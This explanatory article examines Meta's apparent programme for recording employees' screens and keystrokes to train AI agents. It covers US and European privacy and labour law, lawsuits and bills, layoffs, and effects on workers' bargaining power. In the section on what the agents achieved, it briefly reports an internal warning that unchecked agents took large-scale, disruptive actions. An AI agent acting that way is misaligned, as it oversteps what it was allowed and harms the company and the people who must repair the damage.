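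- Under a 2019 NLRB decision, employers can mostly keep organising off their own email systems if they apply the rule evenly.
- Employees who keep working but refuse one part of the job often lose protection. Someone who ignored the pop-up for weeks was on shakier ground than someone who signed the petition.

It is less clear whether the law protected the employee's post about MCI's log files, which disappeared. If Meta deleted it because it criticised working conditions, she may have had a claim, though Meta could have argued that she had disclosed how its security software worked.

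MCI ran in Gmail and Google Chat, so it could also have recorded the organising itself. The NLRB has long prohibited employers from spying on employees who organise. In 2022 its general counsel proposed that the board presume intrusive electronic monitoring illegal when it would discourage organising, but the office withdrew the proposal in February 2025. An employee would therefore have to show that Meta was watching the protest, which is difficult when the program recorded everyone for another reason.

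### What the GDPR would have required

Under the GDPR, an organisation may not use personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds, and telling people about the use is not one of them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Hard limits on a boss’s right to track workers* explains that Irish law still allows employers to monitor employees, under strict conditions on how, when and why they do it.

Three of the six grounds could conceivably cover a programme like MCI. The employment contract is the least promising, because it justifies only what the employer needs to carry out the contract, such as using bank details to pay a salary, and an engineer can do her job without being recorded.

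Consent must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely between employer and employee because few people can refuse their boss without fearing the consequences. The coming layoffs would have made refusing even harder at Meta. The board allows exceptions, such as when a film crew shoots in part of an office and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Bosworth's original rule could not have met this standard because employees had no way to decline. The opt-in version he described in July might, provided that nobody gained or lost by their choice.

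That leaves legitimate interests, the ground companies generally use when they don't want to ask for consent. The company needs a lawful interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the interest must outweigh the harm to the people concerned. Training an AI model can qualify. In May 2025 Meta began training its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, who could object, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. But those posts were already public, whereas MCI took in messages sent to one colleague. Meta would also have struggled to show that compulsory recording was necessary when it could have paid contractors or asked for volunteers. And people have a right to object to this kind of use, so Meta would have had to stop using an objector's data unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

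A company that has a legal ground must also comply with purpose limitation and data minimisation. Purpose limitation bars it from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Data minimisation allows it to collect only what the purpose requires. Meta's stated purpose of teaching a model to use menus and shortcuts would not have justified keeping the words of an email. The broader aim in Bosworth's memo would have justified keeping more, but the intrusion would have been far greater and Meta would have had to admit to it.

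The most serious obstacle is probably the rule on special categories of data, which include health, religion, sexual orientation and union membership. A company may not process such data without an exception such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not an exception. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition covers an entire set of mixed data if it contains even one sensitive item and the data cannot be separated at the time of collection. A day of screenshots from an office laptop is very likely to include someone's sick note. To satisfy the ruling, Meta would have had to filter the recordings before storing them, but the tables that employees could open in June contained private conversations.

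The right to have data deleted is less clear-cut than the press coverage suggests. Europeans can often demand that a company erase their data, unless the company can show that it can't tell whose data it is. The right applies again if the person supplies information that identifies the data as theirs. For example, an employee could give the date and wording of a message she had sent, and Meta would then have to search for it or prove that it couldn't.

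RTÉ points out that workers in Ireland can also make an access request, which forces the employer to disclose what data it holds on them and on what legal basis. If someone complains, the Irish regulator can ask for the employer's written impact assessment. A company that breaks the GDPR's basic principles risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. For Meta, which had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $8 billion, compared with $3,000 in Connecticut.

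### What happened to European employers who recorded screens and keys

The closest precedent is a 2017 judgment of Germany's Federal Labour Court. A small company had emailed its staff that it would log their internet traffic and use of its systems, and asked anyone who disagreed to say so within the week. It then installed a keylogger that saved every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The company fired a web developer after his recordings showed private activity and he admitted working on a computer game and handling some orders for his father's business.

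The employee won. The court held that his silence after the email was not consent, and that an employer could use a keylogger only if it already had concrete grounds to suspect a crime or another serious breach of duty. The company had no such grounds when it installed the software, so it could not use the recordings as evidence. The conduct he had admitted did not justify dismissing him without a warning.

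The judges objected to the recording itself as well as to the dismissal, because a complete log of someone's typing captures private matters and passwords regardless of who reads it later. Meta would say that it did not intend to catch anyone, which is a real difference, but MCI recorded thousands of people whom Meta did not suspect of anything. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, also have a say in the introduction of any technology that could monitor behaviour or performance, whatever the employer plans to do with it. A promise to keep MCI data out of performance reviews would therefore not have removed that right.

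In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 over software that captured employees' screens at regular intervals and tracked their idle time. The software treated 3 to 15 minutes without mouse or keyboard activity as idle, depending on the setting, and the company could deduct that time from people's pay. The authority found no legal basis for this monitoring and noted that the screenshots could reveal private emails, conversations and passwords. It also objected to cameras that continuously filmed staff with sound.

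The fine was small because the company was small. The same authority fined Amazon €32 million, according to RTÉ, over an "excessively intrusive" system for monitoring warehouse workers. In both cases, the employer was measuring how hard people worked. MCI was not supposed to do that, so Meta could argue that the objection to measuring idle time does not apply to it. But the objection that screenshots capture private material applies directly to MCI.

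In Italy, Meta would have had to seek an agreement with union representatives before recording employees. The Workers' Statute of 1970 restricts equipment that can monitor workers remotely to organisational or production needs, safety at work and the protection of company property. Even for these purposes, the employer needs a union agreement or, failing that, a permit from the labour inspectorate. The statute exempts tools that people use to do their work, which covers the laptop and Gmail but hardly a recorder that runs in the background. Violations can be criminal, and Italy's highest court has held that individual workers' consent does not replace the agreement. A union could therefore have refused on behalf of all workers, including those willing to be recorded.

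The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind countries outside the EU such as Britain, set a general limit on workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had prohibited private use of its computers and then printed out an engineer's messages to his brother and his fiancée. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because an employer's instructions cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". In Europe, Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off work laptops would therefore not have been enough to make the recording lawful.

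### A message from Dublin on a Californian screen

Meta avoided most of these problems by not recording on European laptops, but it described a remaining one in its own question-and-answer document. When an employee in Dublin writes to a colleague in California, MCI could capture the message on the colleague's computer. American law requires little more than the colleague's consent, even though the employee in Dublin never agreed to the recording and had no way to decline it.

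Whether the GDPR applies depends partly on where Meta's activities take place. The regulation covers companies established in the EU when they use data in the context of their activities there, even if the computers are elsewhere. The Dublin employee works for an Irish Meta company, which sends her messages to the American parent so that the two companies can work together. European rules on sending data abroad are meant to preserve the data's protection after it arrives. Meta could reply that the recording was a purely American activity because it took place on an American laptop and concerned an American's use of it.

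The GDPR can also apply to a company with no European establishment if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, told Paul and Sterling that a key question is whether the capture counts as monitoring or is merely "incidental". Meta has a decent argument that it isn't monitoring, because the European Data Protection Board takes monitoring to mean that a company collects data about someone's behaviour in order to use it. When Meta records an employee in California to collect their clicks, it isn't studying the person in the EU who wrote to them. That argument is weaker if Meta also wanted to learn how colleagues work together, for instance how a request in a chat leads to a change in a document.

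If the GDPR applies because of the Irish company, Meta needs a legal ground for storing the Dublin employee's words, even if it captures them incidentally. Sardeli said that even limited or indirect capture could break the rules. In her view, it would violate the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, because the messages were meant for work communication and for performing the employee's contract, and feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with those purposes.

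The recipient's company backs up an email, scans it for viruses and perhaps searches it years later in a lawsuit, and nobody expects it to ask the sender each time. A sender can foresee these uses, which are part of running an email system or follow from a legal duty. Training a commercial AI agent is not part of running an email system, and no legal duty requires it. Meta notified its employees abroad, which improves its position on transparency, but a notice does not supply a legal ground.

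Meta made a different argument to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU. A DPC spokesperson told Paul and Sterling that Meta had said EU employees' data and the recording of screens were both outside the tool's "primary purpose". The spokesperson did not elaborate, and Arnold would not discuss Meta's exchanges with regulators.

The statement doesn't rule out that information outside the tool's primary purpose could still end up in its database, as Meta had told its own staff would happen. The statement also describes the screenshots strangely, since Meta could hardly train on the clicks without them. Like Arnold's remark about the tool's focus, it seems to be about what Meta wanted, but the GDPR also applies to what a company collects.

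Johnny Ryan, who directs the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, considered it "essential" that the DPC investigate. He argued that the case concerns every employee a machine could replace, not only Meta's. Sardeli's objection depends on whose data Meta captured and why, so a good filter might in principle resolve it, but Ryan's would remain even if MCI stopped recording Europeans.

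The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since taken a position that supports Sardeli. On 4 December it published its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), after talks with several global technology companies that it did not name. Some of them had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and chat accounts. The DPC told them that this does not comply with the GDPR and called it "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". The companies promised not to do it.

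The non-users are people who write to someone with an agent without knowing it is there. The Dublin employee is in nearly the same position, except that Meta had told her about the software. The statement concerns consumer services and does not mention MCI. A regulator might object less to the use of a chat about a product launch than of a message between friends. Still, if Meta restarted MCI and again captured messages from Europe, it would struggle to explain to the DPC why training on them was acceptable.

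### Complaints, lawsuits and bills since June

As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a formal DPC inquiry into MCI, a GDPR complaint about it or a lawsuit alleging that Meta broke privacy law by using it. The pause probably made such action much less urgent. The cases and bills below address closely related issues but don't settle whether the programme was legal.

On 13 July, 26 employees selected for Meta's May layoffs sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that Meta used AI systems, keystroke and activity data, and other scores to choose whom to dismiss, and that this penalised people who had taken medical or parental leave, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026). Meta says people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims "lack merit". The case concerns discrimination and leave, but the keystroke allegation matters for MCI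 because Meta had promised to use the recordings only for training.

The complaint says Meta was already running the MCI monitoring programme before announcing it under that name. HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the complaint also lists voice, video and location data among what MCI captured in some cases. No other account describes MCI as this extensive. The plaintiffs may have combined it with Meta's older security monitoring, which would also explain how keystroke data could have existed early enough to influence layoffs that Meta confirmed two days after announcing MCI. The public may never learn whether they did, since Meta's employment agreements send individual claims to private arbitration. The plaintiffs asked the court only to halt their dismissals until an independent auditor had reviewed the selection.

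On 27 October, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the data company that Meta partly owns, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It filed them on behalf of people who train AI models through Scale's Outlier platform. noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers record these workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays Reuters. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says contributors are informed and must consent.

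No regulator has ruled yet on the complaints against Scale AI. They could produce the first European decision on recording the keystrokes of people who train AI, though Outlier's workers, unlike Meta's employees, are freelancers who signed up to do that work. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that noyb had to file in each worker's country because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU. Meta's is in Ireland, so the Irish DPC would normally handle a complaint about MCI wherever the employee lived.

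American legislators have been more active, but mostly on other issues. Around the end of September, California enacted a group of workplace AI laws that limit automated firings, surveillance in restrooms and the collection of neural data, and require employers to disclose some AI-driven layoffs, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026). The bill on firings, as the legislature passed it, stops employers from relying solely on an automated system and takes effect in July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. That bill would be relevant to a dispute like the one over Meta's layoffs, but none of the California measures, as described, would stop a company from recording office work to train a model. In New Jersey, the bill promoted by FAIR Act NJ (2026) would restrict AI surveillance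 of off-duty workers, so it would not have affected MCI much either.

Washington state's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would effectively bar employers from using workers' emails and Slack messages to train AI, whether their own models or someone else's, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. If the final text does cover an employer's own models, it would be the first American law aimed at a program like Meta's. Mary Fosse, the bill's sponsor, said employers can currently treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The bill would prohibit the sale of even de-identified records.

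Its supporters were reacting partly to the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, objected that the agreement to sell the airline's data to Google dealt with customers' privacy but did not mention employees'. A federal judge approved the sale in November, after Google and the flight attendants' union had agreed on terms for anonymising the data. The flight attendants got this protection because their union could go to court, whereas Meta's American employees had no union to negotiate for them.

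The European Commission told Carolan in May that the GDPR limits the use of personal data for training, and that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans systems that infer employees' emotions. RTÉ argues that a tool like MCI would also clearly fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. This seems doubtful, because MCI collected data to build an AI system and, according to Meta, did not evaluate anyone. The EU may also add to its rules.

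Li Andersson, the Finnish politician who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, thinks privacy is the wrong basis for such rules. She told Carolan that Meta is less interested in individual workers than in "pooling together the labor of workers to train their algorithmic systems". In December 2025 the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals on managing workers with algorithms, which would restrict automated hiring and firing and give employees more say. The Commission said it might address the subject in a Quality Jobs Act it was considering for the end of 2026. It was also planning to simplify the EU's digital laws, and Andersson feared this would undo protections workers already have.

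## Whether employees were training their replacements

Many Meta employees believed MCI was recording their work so that AI agents could take it over. They were largely right about the aim, because Meta's leaders had been planning since January for agents to do much of the company's daily work with fewer people. But agents trained on MCI data can't have replaced the people Meta laid off in May, since the company had been recording for only four weeks. By July, Zuckerberg was telling staff that agents had improved more slowly than he expected.

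### What Meta's leaders planned

In his memo of 20 April, Bosworth wrote that agents would "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them, but he did not say how many people Meta would need. Few jobs would disappear if every agent needed its own reviewer, but most might if one person could supervise ten agents.

Other Meta executives had described a similar future earlier in the year. On the January earnings call, Zuckerberg said that projects that used to need big teams could now "be accomplished by a single very talented person", Platformer reported. In March, Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of the new Applied AI Engineering unit, said he ultimately wanted agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products, with people monitoring them, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026).

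The best evidence is an investigation that Katie Paul of Reuters published in August, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised at his Hawaii compound in January. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would oversee it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff.

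Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that some scenarios involved cuts of up to 60%. It called them a "scenario planning exercise" for certain teams, according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* adds that the exercise excluded several major units, and that moving people to other work was always an alternative to laying them off. So a team could have shrunk by 60% without 60% of its members losing their jobs.

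Meta had set dates for both waves of cuts and carried out the first. This is stronger evidence of its intentions than the 60% figure alone, because companies sometimes plan cuts they never make. Meta also reorganised teams along the lines of the plan. An internal "AI-Native Playbook" proposed replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title "builder". At least 11 units had introduced pods by June.

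### Whether MCI led to the layoffs

On 23 April, two days after the press reported on MCI, Meta told employees that it would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open posts unfilled. Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making". Meta had forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year, almost double the previous year's (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*).

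The savings could offset only a small part of the planned spending. If each of the 14,000 posts had cost Meta $300,000 a year, an illustrative figure, cutting them would save $4.2 billion, or about 3% of that spending. The financial explanation is therefore true but incomplete, and it doesn't rule out the employees' explanation. Meta was building data centres partly because it expected AI to do more of the work, and it could have cut jobs in May both to help pay for the data centres and because it expected to need fewer people later.

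The order of events is a better argument against a direct link. Meta's executives began planning the restructuring in January, and Reuters reported in March that layoffs could affect 20% or more of the workforce. Meta announced MCI a month later. When the layoffs came on 20 May, the company could have had at most four weeks of recordings, and it would still have had to filter them, divide them into tasks and train on them. Bosworth later told staff that no employee data had been used to train AI.

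The planned November layoffs fit the employees' theory better, because by then Meta would have had about six months of recordings, perhaps enough to improve an agent for some office tasks. However, none of the published documents describes those layoffs as dependent on MCI, and Zuckerberg called them off on the night of 19 May, while the recording was still running. If MCI had existed mainly to make them possible, Meta would have had much less reason to continue it after cancelling them.

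The recording and the layoffs have a common origin. Meta told Reuters that Project OT was a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work "such as producing training data", in the words of The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026). Bosworth's memo had presented the Agent Transformation Accelerator as a drive to collect more internal data, and one of the teams to which Meta transferred people in May had the same name. That team was developing agents to do tasks that employees currently did, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026).

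### The "draft"

Some employees were training AI much more directly than MCI's recordings would have done. In a move employees called "the draft", Meta transferred about 6,500 engineers and product managers to Applied AI, where many wrote coding puzzles and other problems that its models could not yet solve. Most learned of the move from an unexpected email and had to join the unit or leave the company, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

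Meta's compulsory transfers began in April, although many of the people affected heard about them only in May. Some accounts date the transfers to March and others to May because Meta moved people in stages. It created Applied AI in March and asked for volunteers. In the week of 9 April, Saba began telling engineers that he had selected them and that "the transfers aren't optional". On 18 May, Gale announced that Meta was moving 7,000 people into several AI teams, including Applied AI. Some had already moved, and the rest would find out on 20 May, the day of the layoffs.

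The drafted engineers had good reason to think they were training their replacements. Saba had said what the agents were for, and an engineer who writes problems that a model can't solve, then supplies the solutions, is helping to remove one of the reasons for employing her. In the short run, though, the work protected their jobs, because Meta had promised that those who joined would be safe from the May layoffs.

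The drafted employees still disliked the work intensely. "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden," one told WIRED, as quoted in The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Contractors do similar work for much less money. By 25 June, three days after it paused MCI, Meta had told the drafted employees that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to stay. Bosworth admitted the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit's purpose.

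Applied AI, the unit that was supposed to help agents run the company, continued with the employees who stayed, but it apparently needed more managers. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that in September Meta was asking some of its engineers whether they wanted to manage teams again, after a year in which it had removed layers of management.

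### What the agents achieved

Meta's internal figures give some idea of why the plan failed. In June, Bosworth wrote that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents had risen 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them had risen 70%, so the average incident took about 21% more staff time to resolve. An internal post in April had warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

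A 36% increase in features is sizable, if it came from AI. Meta had roughly the same number of employees for most of that year, and a company whose staff become 36% more productive can produce as much as before with about 26% fewer people. But if a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining person must do 2.5 times as much to maintain its output. Bosworth's figures were far below that, even before subtracting the extra hours people spent on repairs. Features also vary in size, and he did not say how many of the new ones were due to agents.

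Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg called off the November cuts. These figures may have persuaded him, but employees' anger or investors' doubts about the AI spending may have mattered more. At the town hall on 2 July, he told staff that for at least four months agent development had not sped up as the company had expected. He said its bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Paul and Rozen report that he expected more significant benefits from AI within three to six months, or between early October and early January.

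Meta has since reported strong results without showing that agents were responsible. On 21 October it announced that revenue had grown 26% in a year, and Zuckerberg said "our investments are paying off". The company had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so revenue per employee rose by almost half. But revenue had grown faster, by 33%, in the first quarter, before the layoffs. Meta sells advertising, so its revenue depends on how many people use its apps and what advertisers will pay, and it can rise for years without any change in how employees work.

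The headcount suggests that Meta has kept Zuckerberg's promise not to make further company-wide layoffs in 2026. Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 it had already laid off. Without them it had about 67,500, and by September that number had fallen by only about 700. The promise doesn't cover 2027 or cuts to individual teams. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending has nearly doubled in a year. Meta therefore remains under pressure to offset that spending.

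### Bargaining power

Recordings can weaken an employee's bargaining position even if no agent ever takes her job, because much of her bargaining power depends on what it would cost her employer to manage without her. Suppose a payroll specialist knows why the system rejects certain entries, and losing her would cost the company $50,000 in mistakes and training. She can ask for a raise of several thousand dollars and expect her manager to take it seriously. If an agent trained on recordings of her work could correct four out of five rejected entries, her departure might cost the company only $10,000. She would still have her job, but her manager could more easily refuse the raise.

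Once a company has a usable recording of an employee's know-how, it can keep using the recording after she resigns. She therefore has the most leverage before the recording starts, but Meta's employees had no chance to negotiate then.

How much employees stood to lose depends on which of Meta's two explanations was right. Knowing how to use a dropdown menu doesn't raise anyone's salary, so employees would have lost almost no bargaining power if an agent learned only this from MCI. A payroll specialist would have lost a good deal if the agent learned which entries to correct and how, which is the kind of knowledge Bosworth's vision required.

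Refusing to be recorded would not have helped her much if her colleagues consented. Suppose 20 people do the same payroll work and the company needs recordings of any five. If she refuses, the company records someone else, and the agent learns to do her job anyway. Each person's recordings are therefore worth very little to the company, although all 20 people together could prevent it from building the agent. The economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues similarly argued in *Too Much Data* (2022) that one person's data reveals information about others, which lowers the price any of them can get for it. The opt-in programme that Bosworth promised in July would therefore protect the privacy of most people who declined, but not their bargaining power.

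Employees would keep more leverage where their knowledge goes out of date quickly or never appears on a screen. A payroll agent trained in April may fail when the tax rules change in January, and the company will then need someone who understands the new rules. The Pragmatic Engineer describes Meta teams that struggled after the company reassigned their key engineers to AI training, because nobody else knew their systems as well. Meta had trouble replacing those engineers despite having tens of thousands of technical staff and a large AI budget.

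Being watched can also weaken employees' position, regardless of what an agent learns from the recordings. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that when employees know they are under surveillance, power in the workplace shifts towards the employer. For example, an employee who thinks her manager might see her messages may avoid discussing pay with colleagues.

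*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, offers some evidence of what happens when a company teaches software its best workers' methods. It covered more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company. An AI tool had learned from past chats which answers worked well, and it suggested replies as workers typed. Workers using it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced improved most, while the best gained little, since the tool was largely passing on what they already did.

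The tool could change the workers' relative positions without anyone losing a job. A new employee using it could do more of what had set an expert apart, and the expert received nothing for supplying the examples. The study did not measure whether experts' pay fell as a result. The tool only suggested text, and an agent that did the work itself might have reduced the value of the new employees' labour too.

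### Pay or a share

Ordinary employment practice gives some support to Meta's argument that it was already paying for the recorded hours. Employers generally own what their staff produce at work, and engineers have always written software that automates tasks, sometimes their colleagues', without receiving royalties. Experienced employees also teach new ones as part of the job, and few expect a bonus if the new person eventually replaces them.

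Training an agent isn't comparable to teaching a new colleague, who can do only one job at one company. Meta could copy an agent as often as it liked and sell it to other companies, so the same recording might affect thousands of jobs.

One possible price for the recordings is what Meta would have paid a contractor. At $50 an hour, six hours of recording a day for 40 working days would come to $12,000 per employee. But much of MCI's data was repetitive, so an hourly rate would have been too high for most of the recordings and far too low for a few rare ones.

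A share of the profits would be fairer in principle but very hard to calculate, because nobody can say how much of the income from an AI agent is due to one specialist's payroll corrections. Payment is easier to work out for film actors, because a digital replica is recognisably one performer. Under the contract that the American actors' union won after its 2023 strike, a studio that uses a digital replica of a performer it has hired must generally pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked.

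Meta pays many employees partly in stock, so those who stay will benefit if agents make the company more profitable. Employees whom the agents replace generally lose their unvested stock, so this arrangement does least for the people with the strongest claim to a share of the gains. A fund for longer severance or retraining would help them without requiring anyone to trace what the agents learned from each person's recordings.

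Employees could also take their share of the gains from AI as free time. Some at Meta apparently tried, because The Next Web reported that Bosworth told staff in August to stop using those gains as a reason to ask for time off. He had a point, given how modest the gains were. But his answer also shows that management decides how to use the gains when employees have no union or contract that settles the matter.

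### Taylor's stopwatches

Employers and workers had a similar dispute more than a century ago over the time studies of the American engineer Frederick Taylor. He stated their purpose openly in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), where he wrote that managers should take on the burden of "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workers had possessed and turning it into rules.

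Taylor did believe in paying for the results. His most famous example was a labourer at Bethlehem Steel whom he called Schmidt. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 12.5 tons of iron a day for $1.15 before he followed instructions, and 47.5 tons for $1.85 afterwards. Historians have found that Taylor embellished the story, but his figures still show how he thought the gains should be divided. Schmidt did 3.8 times as much work for 1.6 times the pay, and the cost of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents.

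Schmidt got a raise because Bethlehem still needed someone to carry the iron. A company with an agent that can do the recorded work may not need the worker, so it has less reason to share the gains. Platformer's comparison of MCI with Taylorism understates this difference. Taylor's method could make a skilled worker easier to replace with a cheaper one, whereas Bosworth hoped to have software do most of the work.

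Workers resisted Taylor with some success. In 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, went on strike after one of them refused to work under a stopwatch and lost his job. Congress investigated and later barred the army from using its funds for stopwatch studies, a ban that lasted for decades. Unlike Meta's American employees, the moulders had a union and an employer that depended on Congress for money.

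### Whether work disappears or changes

Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects automation to eliminate more jobs than training AI creates. Asked about contractors who train AI, he told *60 Minutes* that their number is "small relative to the number of people who will be replaced", according to Token Runner. He added, "that's the whole point of automation". The United States has roughly 18 million office and administrative workers, so if agents eliminated 1% of their jobs, about 180,000 people would be out of work, six times Mercor's 30,000 contractors.

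His argument also shows that workers outside Meta would have borne most of the harm if MCI had succeeded. Meta wanted agents for "people", not only for its own staff, and it now sells or gives away several. An agent trained on recordings of Meta's accountants processing invoices could replace a clerk at an insurance company, and paying Meta's employees for the recordings would not help that clerk.

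Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave the opposing view on the same programme. "You're changing human work," he said, calling this evolution "natural". He profits from the change, but his view has some historical support. When a task becomes cheaper, customers often buy more of the product, and the company needs people for the tasks that machines still can't do. If agents halved the cost of developing an app, small businesses that couldn't afford one before might order one, and someone would still have to find out what each customer wanted.

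Zuckerberg has taken much the same position. In an essay published over the summer, he predicted an abundance of jobs but conceded that "company sizes may shrink". Both could happen if many small companies replaced a few large ones. But an employee who loses her job at Meta isn't guaranteed one at these smaller companies, which may not exist yet, and she may have to accept lower pay while she waits.

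So far, work at Meta has changed more than it has disappeared. Engineers spent more time fixing what agents had broken, and thousands of them wrote training problems instead of building products. But this reflects what agents could do in the first half of 2026. They have improved since, and agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer people to correct their work.

Evidence from the wider economy suggests that inexperienced workers are the first to lose work to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and found that employment had fallen among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but had held steady or grown among older people in the same occupations. Other economists have argued that higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in the technology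 industry explain part of the decline.

The three economists suggested that AI more easily replaces what people learn from books and courses than what they learn from years on the job. Almost nobody writes down what they learn on the job, which has protected experienced workers so far. Recording them every day is a way to collect that knowledge. If such recordings work, a senior accountant could lose her advantage over a graduate in her first year.
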